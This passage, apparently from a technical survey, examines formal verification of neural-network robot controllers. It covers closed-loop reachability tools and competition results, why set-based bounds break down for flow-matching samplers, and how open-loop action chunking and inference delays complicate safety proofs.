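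Taylor models deal with nonlinear plants. They describe the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus a small interval for the remaining error. For a pendulum with an angle $\theta$ of at most 0.5 radians, for example,

$$\sin\theta = \theta - \frac{\theta^3}{6} + r, \qquad |r| < 0.0003$$

Only $r$ is treated as an interval, so the dependence on $\theta$ is preserved. But the polynomials can be large. A cubic polynomial in 12 variables can have 455 terms, so tools drop the high-order terms and enlarge the interval to cover them.

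CLIPPER also extends branch and bound from the network to the whole loop. It can split a network unit, as tools for isolated networks do, or a state variable at any time step. It picks a split by using gradients to estimate how much each one would improve the final bound. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the initial set, allowing each method 96 parts. On the two systems they tested, CLIPPER's final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume, and the computation took 25% and 15% longer.

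A proof can also start from the unsafe region and work backwards. In the halving example, if $x \ge 2$ is unsafe, only states with $x \ge 4$ can reach it in one step, and only those with $x \ge 8$ in two. The initial set $[-1, 1]$ contains none of these states, so the system is safe. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis for nonlinear systems.

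To show that the robot avoids a region, a tool that works backwards needs a set containing every state that could lead there under some disturbance. To show that the robot reaches a goal, the tool needs a set containing only states that lead there under every disturbance. An approximation can therefore include extra states in the first case, but can only leave states out in the second. Working backwards through a network is also hard because many different inputs can produce the same command.

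Older tools differ mainly in how they represent the network. Verisig rewrote it as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, so that existing tools could analyse it. ReachNN approximated the network with Bernstein polynomials, POLAR used Taylor models, and NNV used star sets, which are defined by linear constraints. NNV still competes in VNN-COMP and came fifth in 2026.

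### What tools achieve in a loop

ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, has a category for networks that control a moving system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of these results, with times in seconds for three of the tools. CORA represents sets with polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant.

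| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Run length | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 commands | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 commands | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 commands | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 commands | 411.6 | 134.9 | no proof |
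| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 commands | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 commands | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 commands | no proof | no result | no proof |

The quadrotor is the largest system in the table for which a tool found a proof. Its controller has roughly 9,000 parameters, while the largest network in VNN-COMP has about 15,000 times as many. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each uncertain starting range was shrunk to a hundredth of its width, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct from the full range. A failure like this to verify the full range is evidence about the method's precision, not the controller.

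The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The organizers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and the set of solved problems barely changed. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14, because its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software.

Training can do much more than a faster verification tool to make a controller easier to verify, at least for controllers of this size. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. This cut CORA's verification time from 411.6 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

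Long runs remain hard to verify even for small systems. A cart balancing a pole has only four state variables, but its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 over the ten-second run. CORA proved the property only from a starting region with 40% of the original width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high command rate makes the bounds looser. The specification for the gripper and the hand covers 20 seconds at 20 commands a second, or 400 commands.

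CLIPPER was tested on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, so its times are not directly comparable with those in the table. Of the eight problems whose specifications hold, it certified six, each with at most six state variables. It took 0.5 seconds on adaptive cruise control and 79.1 seconds on the unicycle. OvertPoly, an earlier tool that encodes the network and the plant as one optimization problem, took 3,941 seconds on the unicycle. CORA took 13.3 seconds, probably because its sets can rotate with the vehicle while CLIPPER stores boxes. No tool in that comparison, including CLIPPER, solved the quadrotor. A discrete-time proof does not cover what happens between steps, so a gripper could in principle pass through a thin obstacle without any computed state touching it.

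### What the methods take for granted

All these closed-loop results depend on a state with few dimensions. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables from its joint angles and speeds alone, two more than the quadrotor. The position and orientation of a cup add six more, and a controller that reads camera images has far more inputs.

The methods also need equations for the plant, with a bounded set of disturbances. In the unicycle benchmark, one equation includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001. Engineers can write accurate equations for a free-moving vehicle more easily than for fingers closing on an object whose friction and weight they don't know. A larger disturbance set can cover some of that uncertainty, but it also enlarges the reachable set at every step.

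The network has to be deterministic, giving one command for each state. Even a small amount of choice can make verification much harder. In an aircraft benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a network advises a pilot, who may respond to some advice with any of three accelerations, and the specification covers every possible response. Ten steps with three choices each allow 59,049 sequences. The three tools that reported results on this benchmark replaced the choice with a fixed rule, such as always taking the middle value.

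Finally, the controller has to read the current state and compute a new command at every control step. The halving in the example depends on each command responding to the latest value of $x$. In most ARCH-COMP analyses, the command stays constant until the next reading. The fourth tool, immrax, instead models the network as updating its command continuously. With that assumption, it found a violation in a pendulum benchmark that the other three tools had verified with the same network and specification.

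## Why the bounds fail on a generative sampler

With the observation fixed, one call of a flow-matching policy has the same structure as the control loops above. The partly formed action chunk is the state, and each sampler step moves it a short distance along the velocity the network returns.

An analyst could start from a box of noise vectors, bound the velocity over that box, compute the next set and repeat until the last step. The final set would contain every chunk that the sampler can produce from the box. For policies of current size, it would also contain too many other chunks to be useful for a proof. Some of this excess comes from the bounding method. But samplers also turn some nearly identical noise vectors into very different chunks, and a better method cannot remove that variation.

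### Repeating the same network

The simplest bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose this constant is 10. Two partly formed chunks at distance $d$ then receive velocities that differ by at most $10d$. With ten sampler steps, each step adds a tenth of that difference, so the distance at most doubles. Over the whole call, it can grow by a factor of

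$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

With four longer steps, the limit is a factor of 3.5 per step, or 150 for the call.

Actual growth can be far smaller. In *One Trajectory, Two Requirements*, Rautela (2026) measured how small changes develop inside π0.5. Its sampler takes ten steps and works on 320 numbers, but the robot receives only 70 (ten commands of seven values each). In one example with 1/32 of the flow time left, 319 of the 320 eigenvalues of the local linear approximation indicated contraction, meaning that nearby chunks were moving closer together.

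The strongest contraction rate was roughly $1/t$ when a fraction $t$ of the flow time was left. At the last of ten steps, $t$ is 0.1 and the rate is about 10, so the step multiplies a small difference by about $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$. The Lipschitz bound uses only the size of this rate, not its direction, so it allows for a doubling in the same step. The gap between the bound and the actual effect is smaller at earlier steps. Rautela tested 30 observations with a single noise draw and considered only infinitesimal changes, so the measurements are not a proof, but they suggest that a loose bound on a sampler is weak evidence of an erratic policy.

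Propagating sets keeps track of direction, but the computed sets can still grow while the true set shrinks, as in the control loops above. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) gives an example with zonotopes, which are sets built by adding up line segments. In runs of up to 40 time steps on two systems, the set of sampled states shrank by a factor of more than 10,000, but the zonotope enclosure became over 100 times larger than that set.

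A proof that analyses the continuous flow instead of the steps that approximate it must also bound the difference between the two, because the robot runs the steps. On five observations, Rautela found that π0.5 needed 4 to 9 steps to come within 5% of an accurately computed flow, and 87 to 112 steps to come within 1%. *Denoising Tells When to Replan* (2026) applies the usual theoretical bound on this difference to flow-based policies. That bound again assumes that error grows as fast as possible throughout, and the paper notes that the error can equal the bound only if every step is at its worst at once.

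### Too many boxes of noise

Splitting the input set made bounds tighter for feedforward controllers. Cutting each of the 112 noise coordinates in half once gives

$$2^{112} \approx 5 \times 10^{33}$$

boxes. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ years, and each box would still span several standard deviations in every direction. For the 320 coordinates of π0.5, the number of boxes is about $2 \times 10^{96}$.

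Branch and bound does not have to split every coordinate. If the sampler contracts most differences, a few directions in the noise may determine almost all of the chunk, and splitting along those would be enough. But as Rautela points out, such a direction can mix many coordinates, so splitting one coordinate at a time does not isolate it. An analyst could rotate the coordinates first, since Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation. However, the important directions probably change with the observation, so each new camera image would need a new rotation. The image generators in VNN-COMP avoid the problem because they have only five inputs.

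### Two routes around the cup

Suppose a single number $a$ describes where the gripper passes the cup. The demonstrations go left half the time and right half the time, with $a$ spread around $-1$ or $+1$ with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sampler has to turn one standard normal number $z$ into this distribution. The increasing map that does so sends $z = 0$ to $a = 0$, and its slope there is the density of the noise divided by the density of the demonstrations:

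$$T'(0) = \frac{\varphi(0)}{p(0)} \approx \frac{0.399}{0.0000074} \approx 54{,}000$$

The slope is so large because the demonstrations almost never pass through the middle. The sampler must reproduce their distribution, so only a tiny interval of noise values can lead to the middle.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that no cleverer map avoids this. For two Gaussian modes with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, any function $g$ that produces the distribution exactly from Gaussian noise satisfies

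$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \ge \sigma \exp\left( \frac{\|m_2 - m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2} - \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)^2}{2} \right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the cup, the right-hand side is again about 54,000, so the increasing map is already as gentle as possible. A 90:10 split lowers the figure only to about 24,000. The bound does not depend on the number of noise coordinates. It therefore also covers diffusion samplers that add fresh noise at each step, since their output is still a function of Gaussian numbers. If the gap between the modes is completely empty, the theorem implies that no function with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce the distribution.

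A sampler can be this steep even if its network is not. Ten steps that each triple a small difference multiply it by 59,049. Salmona and colleagues trained a diffusion model on two well-separated modes and found that it reproduced both while its network kept a relatively small Lipschitz constant. They attribute this to the repeated use of the network.

*Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (2026) derives the factor for each step of a flow-matching sampler in a one-dimensional case where the modes are single points at $-1$ and $+1$ and the network has learned the velocity perfectly. With ten steps, the first factor at the midpoint is 0.9 and the last three are 3.3, 10.5 and 90. Multiplying the factors gives the slopes in the table. The last column, which follows from the same recursion, shows how often the sampler would aim the gripper at the middle.

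| Sampler steps | Slope at the midpoint | Samples between −0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 11 | 4% |
| 10 | about 4,500 | 0.01% |

Fewer steps reduce the map's slope, which makes it easier to bound, but they also send more chunks towards the cup. The percentages are only illustrative because real demonstrations are not concentrated at two points, but the conflict between the two aims is general. In the first example, 0.6% of demonstrations lie between $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. Salmona and colleagues' theorem implies that a sampler whose slope never exceeds 10, and which chooses both sides equally often, must put at least 4% of its chunks in that range.

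A smoother sampler can avoid this conflict by dropping one of the routes. Salmona and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that produces its output in one pass, and its output concentrated on one mode. They count this as a failure because they wanted a model that reproduces the data. But a robot that always passes the cup on the left may be acceptable, and it would be easier to verify.

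### Convex sets and the space between the routes

Boxes and zonotopes are convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their points. If a region of noise includes one draw whose chunk passes the cup on the left and another whose chunk passes it on the right, any convex set containing both chunks also contains their average, which goes through the cup. The check therefore reports a possible collision, however tight the bounds are.

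Splitting the noise region helps with the parts that lead to only one route, but some parts must still contain draws for both routes. Suppose the gripper must stay at table height and the cup blocks the direct path. Then the left route can't be changed gradually into the right route without touching the cup. Since the sampler is a continuous function of the noise, any connected noise region that produces both routes must also include a draw that produces a collision. If the cup occupies $|a| < 0.1$ in the example, about one draw in 300,000 produces a collision.

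The claim "no collision for every noise vector in the box" is then false, so no verification method can prove it. Cutting off extreme noise values does not help, because the noise vectors that lead to collisions are near the centre of the box.

In one dimension, a simple remedy is to redraw $z$ whenever $|z| < 0.01$. This rejects 0.8% of draws, and every remaining chunk passes at least 0.5 units from the centre. The steepest remaining slope is about 7, down from 54,000. Salmona and colleagues mention earlier work on image generators that rejects samples where the generator is very steep. A robot policy could do the same, but in 112 dimensions the boundary between the routes is an unknown surface that changes with the observation. A verifier would have to prove that the rejection rule removes every draw near that surface.

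Sets with separate pieces could then represent the two routes without including the space between them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which represent separate pieces with binary variables. Its method handles all the repetitions of a recurrent network in one stage, and a parameter limits the number of binary variables and hence the complexity of the set. A sampler also applies the same network repeatedly, so the method could apply there too, although a large transformer would need many more binary variables than a small recurrent network.

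### Attention layers and camera images

Attention layers are one reason transformer action heads are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Each attention layer computes weighted averages in which both the weights and the values depend on the input. Suppose a layer averages two values with weights that add to 1, and each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. If both values are 5, the average is always 5, but interval propagation treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 1.2 to 8.8. Linear bounds can keep some of the dependence between the weights, but they also need separate approximations for the layer's exponentials and for its products of varying quantities.

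Tools differ in which of these operations they support. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a fast new implementation of CROWN and α-CROWN. The implementation supports fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalization, ReLU and, in CROWN only, the sigmoid function. The paper's list of supported operations omits softmax, which computes attention weights, and layer normalization, which most transformers use. α,β-CROWN can bound attention, at least in the small VNN-COMP transformers described earlier.

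To verify a policy over a set of camera images, an analyst must propagate bounds through the whole backbone, which even in the smaller policies discussed earlier is far larger than any network in VNN-COMP. The analyst can avoid this by fixing the images, computing the context $c$ once and bounding only the action head, but the resulting proof holds only for those exact pixel values and does not extend to the next frame.

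Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, consider direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. They say that when a network controls a moving system, current tools can handle only up to a few hundred neurons, because the bounds loosen as the network grows.

### Fixing the noise

If the policy always starts from the same noise vector $z^*$, the problem no longer includes the 112 noise dimensions. The number of passes through the network and the steepness stay the same, but the steepness now appears in the response to the observation.

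In the cup example, suppose the chance that a demonstrator goes left rises by 10 percentage points for every centimetre that the cup is further to the right. With $z^* = 0$, the policy takes the median of the demonstrated positions, so it switches sides where the two routes are equally common. At that point, the gripper's passing position changes with the cup's position at a rate of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.0000074} \approx 13{,}000 \text{ units per centimetre}$$

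If the specification's range of cup positions includes the point where the policy switches sides, a continuous policy hits the cup for at least one position in that range. A continuous feedforward controller that switches sides has the same problem, so the problem comes from having two routes and does not require randomness.

The choice of vector can move the switch. With $z^* = -2$, the policy goes left whenever at least 2.3% of demonstrators would, which moves the switch by nearly 5 cm. A specification that allows the cup to move up to 2 cm in either direction from the position where demonstrators split evenly would then contain no switch. Patil and colleagues searched for fixed vectors with high success rates, and a developer could use a similar search to find vectors that keep the policy on one route. However, the vector has to keep the policy on that route at every call, because the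 arm's movement changes the observation. Testing also does not prove that no switch exists between the tested positions.

### One-step and streaming samplers

A one-step sampler produces the chunk in a single pass. An ordinary flow-matching network run for one step would return only the average chunk, so developers train a network specifically for one-step sampling. They often use distillation, in which the network learns to reproduce the result of a sampler with more steps. FlowPolicy, a one-step policy that Rautela cites, instead trains its network for consistency across points of the flow.

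Sampling in a single pass prevents errors from multiplying from step to step, but that pass must then contain all the steepness that the longer sampler built up gradually. Salmona and colleagues tested two one-pass generators, a variational autoencoder and a GAN, on modes at $-10$ and $+10$ with a standard deviation of 1, for which their bound requires a Lipschitz constant of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The autoencoder placed many samples between the modes, and the GAN missed parts of the distribution. Neither network was distilled from a multi-step sampler, so one-step policies may do better, but the theorem also applies to them.

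*Streaming Flow Policy* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shortens the computation in another way, by running the flow through the space of single commands. The sampler draws a starting point close to the last command, and each step of the flow produces the next command, which the robot can execute immediately. If each command has seven values, the starting noise has seven dimensions, and halving each dimension gives only 128 boxes. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the policy averaged 95.1% with state inputs and took 3.5 milliseconds. A 100-step diffusion policy scored 92.9% and took 40.2 milliseconds. With image inputs, the diffusion policy scored higher, 87.0% to 83.9%.

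For verification, this policy resembles a conventional control loop with a seven-dimensional state, which existing tools can handle if the network is small enough. But a chunk of 16 commands still takes about 16 passes, and the narrow starting distribution makes the switch steeper. If the starting noise in the cup example has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the required slope rises from 54,000 to about 270,000.

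Jiang and colleagues also explain that their training matches the distribution of commands at each moment, but not necessarily the distribution of whole sequences. The policy can therefore join parts of different demonstrations into a motion that nobody demonstrated. It can learn local constraints, such as joint limits, but not constraints that depend on the whole sequence. There appears to be no published set-based verification of a streaming flow policy.

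### A flow policy small enough to bound

Only one published paper appears to compute set-based bounds on a flow policy. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes zonotope enclosures for the action chunks of a policy simplified for the purpose. The policy has no noise input, because its flow starts from the encoded observation, and it takes only one sampler step. It uses ReLU in place of smooth activation functions, and it replaces layer normalization with batch normalization, which becomes a fixed linear operation after training.

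The analysis also leaves out the image encoder. Two camera images pass through a frozen network, and a linear layer compresses the resulting 1,024 features to 32. The enclosure starts from a box around these 32 numbers. It then passes through a velocity network of two to four layers, each 512 or 1,024 units wide, and then through a decoder that produces ten commands of seven values each.

Even this single step gave very loose bounds after ordinary training. Huang and colleagues found that the enclosure was typically about 500 to 1,000 times as wide as the largest change in the commands that an attack could find inside the same box. They then trained the policy with a penalty on the width, which reduced the ratio to about 16. The attack may have missed somewhat larger changes, so these ratios could overstate the looseness. But if four steps each multiplied the looseness by 16, the final set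 would be more than 65,000 times too wide.

After this training, the enclosure extended 1.7 to 3.3 units to either side in its widest coordinate, while the attack changed the commands by 0.10 to 0.19 units. LIBERO's controller normally takes commands between $-1$ and $1$, so the enclosure excluded almost none of them in that coordinate.

The policy needed the 32-number layer to keep working. Applying the same training directly to the 1,024 features made the enclosures small, but the policy then succeeded in at most half of its trials, and under stricter width targets it always failed. With the smaller layer, the policy reached 85% success both with and without camera disturbances on three of ten LIBERO tasks. A comparison policy trained without the width penalty did so on one.

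The enclosure is valid for every point in the box, but the box is based on measurements of how small camera movements shift the 32 numbers. In tests with the camera rotated by up to one degree and moved by up to one millimetre along each axis, the box contained the actual shifts for 76% to 100% of starting conditions, depending on the training run. The final guarantee that Huang and colleagues report is therefore statistical. It comes from 200 starting conditions, each with a randomly drawn camera position, and gives an upper bound on how far the commands will change in 99% of new cases from the same distribution.

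## What open-loop execution of a chunk does to the proof

The second difficulty, after sampling, is that the robot carries out several commands from a chunk before it calls the policy again. This applies even to OpenVLA-OFT, which regresses its chunk without sampling. In most ARCH-COMP problems, the controller corrects the motion at every control step, which helps keep the reachable set small. A proof for a chunked policy cannot rely on that correction until the next call.

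### Error growth within a chunk

Let $e_k$ be the distance, after $k$ commands, between the robot's state and the state it would have reached without disturbances. Each step multiplies the existing error by some factor $a$ and adds a new disturbance of at most $w$, for example from friction:

$$e_{k+1} \le a\,e_k + w$$

If the chunk starts with no error, then after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le w\,(1 + a + \dots + a^{H-1}) = w\,\frac{a^H - 1}{a - 1}$$

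or $Hw$ if $a = 1$. The table gives this bound for a disturbance of 1 mm per step.

| Growth per step | After 8 steps | After 16 steps | After 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 5.7 mm | 8.1 mm | 10.0 mm |
| $a = 1$ | 8 mm | 16 mm | 64 mm |
| $a = 1.05$ | 9.5 mm | 24 mm | 434 mm |

With $a = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 10 mm, however long the chunk is. With $a = 1.05$, a controller could keep the error within the same limit by measuring the state before every command and subtracting 0.15 times the error, since $1.05 - 0.15 = 0.9$. A chunk executed open-loop can't make this correction because the robot doesn't use new measurements until the chunk ends.

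The value of $a$ depends on the low-level controller and the task. If the chunk consists of position targets, the controller pulls the arm towards each target, so the effect of a knock fades and $a < 1$. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point to this tracking as the usual source of stability in robot manipulation. If the commands are changes in position and the controller adds each one to the measured position, a knock stays at its full size, so $a = 1$. If the commands are motor torques, nothing pulls the robot back, and $a$ can exceed 1.

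A low-level controller stabilises only the arm. A block that the gripper pushes with one fingertip tends to turn away from the fingertip, so the block's error can grow even when the arm tracks its targets perfectly. The controller cannot influence a person's hand either. In the 0.4 seconds that eight commands take, a hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 40 cm, four times the clearance in the example specification. Any proof of that specification must therefore assume a limit on the hand's speed.

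At the next call, the policy observes where the robot has ended up and can correct the error. In the unstable case with eight commands per call, each chunk adds up to 9.5 mm of deviation. If each chunk also halves the deviation it starts with, the deviation at the calls stays below 19 mm. If the chunks don't respond to the deviation, each one multiplies it by $1.05^8 \approx 1.48$, and it grows without limit. An unstable task thus requires a bound on how the sampled chunk changes with the observation, which is hard to obtain for steep samplers. With $a = 0.9$, the tracking error stays below 10 mm without this bound, but a proof must still show that the chunk's target is safe.

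### What a loop proof has to track

In the simplest arrangement, the robot waits while the policy computes. A proof can then proceed one policy call at a time, treating each chunk as one long step and checking the states in between. But the robot stands idle or repeats its last command at every chunk boundary, as *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) describes. This arrangement avoids the pause only if the policy finishes within a single control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable. Many systems therefore compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

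*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the resulting delay as

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor$$

where $\delta$ is the computing time and $\Delta t$ the length of a control step. ScaleVLA's median of 216 milliseconds gives $d = 4$ at 20 commands a second. A worst-case proof should use the longest computing time instead of the median, and should round up, because after 216 milliseconds the robot has already begun its fifth step.

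What happens next now depends on the commands left in the old chunk as well as on the positions and speeds of the arm and the objects. The robot will carry out four more of these commands whatever the new observation shows. Each command has seven values, so the four add 28 variables to the state, which grows from 14 to 42 for the arm alone. Between calls, the proof must also track which step of the chunk the robot has reached and how long the current computation has been running.

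The delay also changes which part of a chunk the robot uses. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with 12 commands per chunk, eight executed per call, and a delay of four steps. The robot skips the first four commands of the new chunk, because their steps have already passed, and runs the fifth to the twelfth. *VLASH* (2025) describes a simpler scheme in which the robot runs the chunk from its first command, four steps late. These are different control loops, and a proof that assumes the robot executes the first eight commands on time covers neither. In the *JEPA-Tuner* scheme, the image used to generate the last command is up to 0.6 seconds old when that command ends, long enough for the hand to move 60 cm.

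Acting on old observations can make a stable loop unstable. In the earlier example, a command of $-0.5x$ halved the distance to the target at every step. If the command instead uses the distance from three steps before,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-3}$$

a robot that has been waiting at distance 1 overshoots to $-1.25$, then swings back to 1.5, and the swings keep growing. A proof that left out the delay would certify this loop as safe.

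Real delays also vary. *DynamicVLA* (2026) uses a single delay value in its equations only to simplify the notation. *World Action Models in Real Time* distinguishes the true camera-to-motor delay from the controller's estimate of it. The proof has to cover every combination of true and estimated delay that can occur. Developers could limit these combinations with a timeout that stops the robot, provided that stopping is safe.

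Because each call uses fresh noise, consecutive chunks can take different routes around the cup. At the seam, where one chunk takes over from another, the target then jumps across the cup in a single control step, and the arm may hit the cup even though neither chunk would cause a collision on its own. If both routes remain open for the first five calls, the sampler can produce $2^5 = 32$ sequences of routes, and a proof has to cover them all. Waiting for the policy to finish computing does not prevent these jumps, though *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* notes that computing during execution makes them worse.

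### Real-time chunking

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) smooth the transitions between chunks by making each new chunk continue the old one. They treat the task like inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing region so that it fits the rest of the picture. The old chunk supplies the known part, and the sampler fills in what follows.

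In the running example with a delay of four, eight commands of the old chunk remain when the computation starts. The robot will execute the first four before the new chunk is ready, so the method freezes them. It uses the next four as a guide, with a weight that falls gradually to zero, so the policy can still react somewhat to the new image. The last eight commands of the new chunk lie beyond the end of the old one, so the sampler generates them freely. Black and colleagues require the execution horizon $s$ to satisfy $d \le s \le H - d$, which here allows any value from 4 to 12. The method works with existing diffusion and flow policies without retraining, and they report that a robot using it lit a match despite very long delays.

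Smoother transitions between chunks make the proof harder. The new chunk now depends on all eight remaining commands, so the proof has 56 extra state variables at each call instead of 28. The guidance also uses gradients, so each sampler step depends on the network's derivatives as well as its output, and a verifier would have to bound both. A route sampled at one call tends to persist, so a claim about the next chunk has to hold for every old chunk it might continue.

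Timing can also become part of the state. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), which uses real-time chunking with 32 commands per chunk, estimates the delay by averaging the last ten computing times and uses the estimate to set the guidance weights. Two robots with the same position, images, noise and old chunk can therefore receive different new chunks because one robot's computer was briefly slow. If a call takes longer than estimated, the robot also executes old commands that the sampler had treated as open to change, and the transition to the new chunk may be less smooth than intended.

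A later version moves the work into training. The network learns to complete a chunk whose first $d$ commands are given, with delays drawn at random and short delays more likely than long ones. According to *React When You Need To* (2026), this removes the extra computation the gradients require. It also makes the policy easier to analyse, because the committed commands become an ordinary input to the network and the derivatives disappear. Neither version guarantees a bound on the jump at a seam, but a program can measure the jump as soon as the new chunk arrives.

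### When chunks keep errors from compounding

Robot learning theorists have studied a related question: if a policy imitates a demonstrator with small errors, how far does the robot stray over a whole task? Their main tool is incremental stability. Suppose two copies of a system start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive commands $u_k$ and $u_k'$. The system is exponentially stable in this sense if, for some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$,

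$$\|x_t - x_t'\| \le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1 - x_1'\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{t-1-k}\|u_k - u_k'\|$$

so the effect of any past difference dies away. The example with $a = 0.9$ satisfies this with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. A system is open-loop stable if the inequality holds without any feedback from the policy.

Stability alone does not prevent errors from compounding. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control. Its result covers smooth, deterministic policies that compute one command from the current state. On the worst of these tasks, the execution error over $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T\epsilon$, up to a ceiling, where $\epsilon$ is the error that a learner can achieve on the demonstration data. (The 1.05 is a constant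 of the construction, unrelated to the table above.) The construction uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite feedback, so any smooth policy that fits the demonstrations makes errors grow in at least one of them.

In simulations of such a system by Simchowitz and colleagues, the execution error rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands did better than any learned policy. Policies that executed chunks of four or eight commands avoided the exponential growth in error, which the researchers attribute to the stability of the system during each chunk. But they prove that if the system may be unstable, the growth can reach $2^T$ for every policy that learns only from demonstrations, including chunked ones.

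Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which chunks help. The real system must be open-loop stable, and the policy must behave as if it planned each chunk with an internal model that its own control stabilizes. This model need not resemble the real system. Under these conditions, if the robot executes enough commands per call, the total squared error over the task is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The number of commands needed grows only logarithmically with the stability constants.

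A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the policy amplifies a deviation fivefold at the seam between chunks, and the system's stability then multiplies it by 0.9 at each step. With chunks of eight commands, the net factor is $5 \times 0.9^8 \approx 2.2$, so deviations grow from chunk to chunk. With chunks of 16, it is about 0.93, so they shrink. Predicting 16 commands but executing only one would not help, because the policy would amplify deviations at every step.

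The experiments are consistent with this account. Longer open-loop execution helped on a simulated tool-hanging task with position control, even though the policy was deterministic and read the full state. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a low-level position controller, chunking was "disastrous". For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead propose disturbing the demonstrator's commands while recording some of the data, so that the data include the demonstrator's recoveries. Their error bound for this method grows in proportion to task length.

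Both papers assume a deterministic demonstrator. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, allow demonstrators who sometimes go left and sometimes right. Their policy samples a chunk of small feedback controllers instead of plain commands:

$$\kappa_k(x) = \bar u_k + K_k(x - \bar x_k)$$

Each controller outputs the command $\bar u_k$ when the robot is at the planned state $\bar x_k$, and adds a correction to it when the robot is elsewhere. They argue that robots with position control do this implicitly. Their theorem assumes that these controllers stabilise the motion around every demonstration.

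It also requires total variation continuity, meaning a small change in the observation causes only a small change in the probabilities of different chunks. If the cup moves by a millimetre, the probability of going left may rise from 50% to 51% but not to 100%. Each sampled chunk can still go clearly left or right. Block and colleagues obtain this property by adding Gaussian noise to the observations, in training and on the robot. A proof for such a policy has to include that noise as well as the sampler's.

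Under these assumptions, the probability that the robot's state or command differs from the demonstrator's by more than $\varepsilon$ at a given time step is at most

$$N\,\gamma(\varepsilon) + \sum_{h=1}^{N}\Delta_h$$

for a run of $N$ chunks, when the two sets of runs are paired as favourably as possible. Here $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ limits how much the chunk probabilities change when the observation shifts by $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta_h$ is the sampler's error on the $h$-th chunk of the demonstrations. If both are 0.1% and a run has 50 chunks, the bound is 10%. The error therefore grows in proportion to the number of chunks instead of exponentially.

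In a test with a simulated quadrotor, a policy that learned the feedback controllers from one demonstration did better than one that learned plain commands from ten. Jiang and colleagues used a related idea in their streaming policy by training the flow to return to the demonstrated path. This raised the average score on Push-T with state inputs from 84.0% to 95.1%. But their correction acts on the commands as the sampler generates them, and does not respond to new sensor readings within a chunk.

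### Why closeness to the demonstrator is not safety

These theorems bound the difference between the robot's motion and the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator sometimes comes within 8 cm of the person's hand, a perfect imitator will too.

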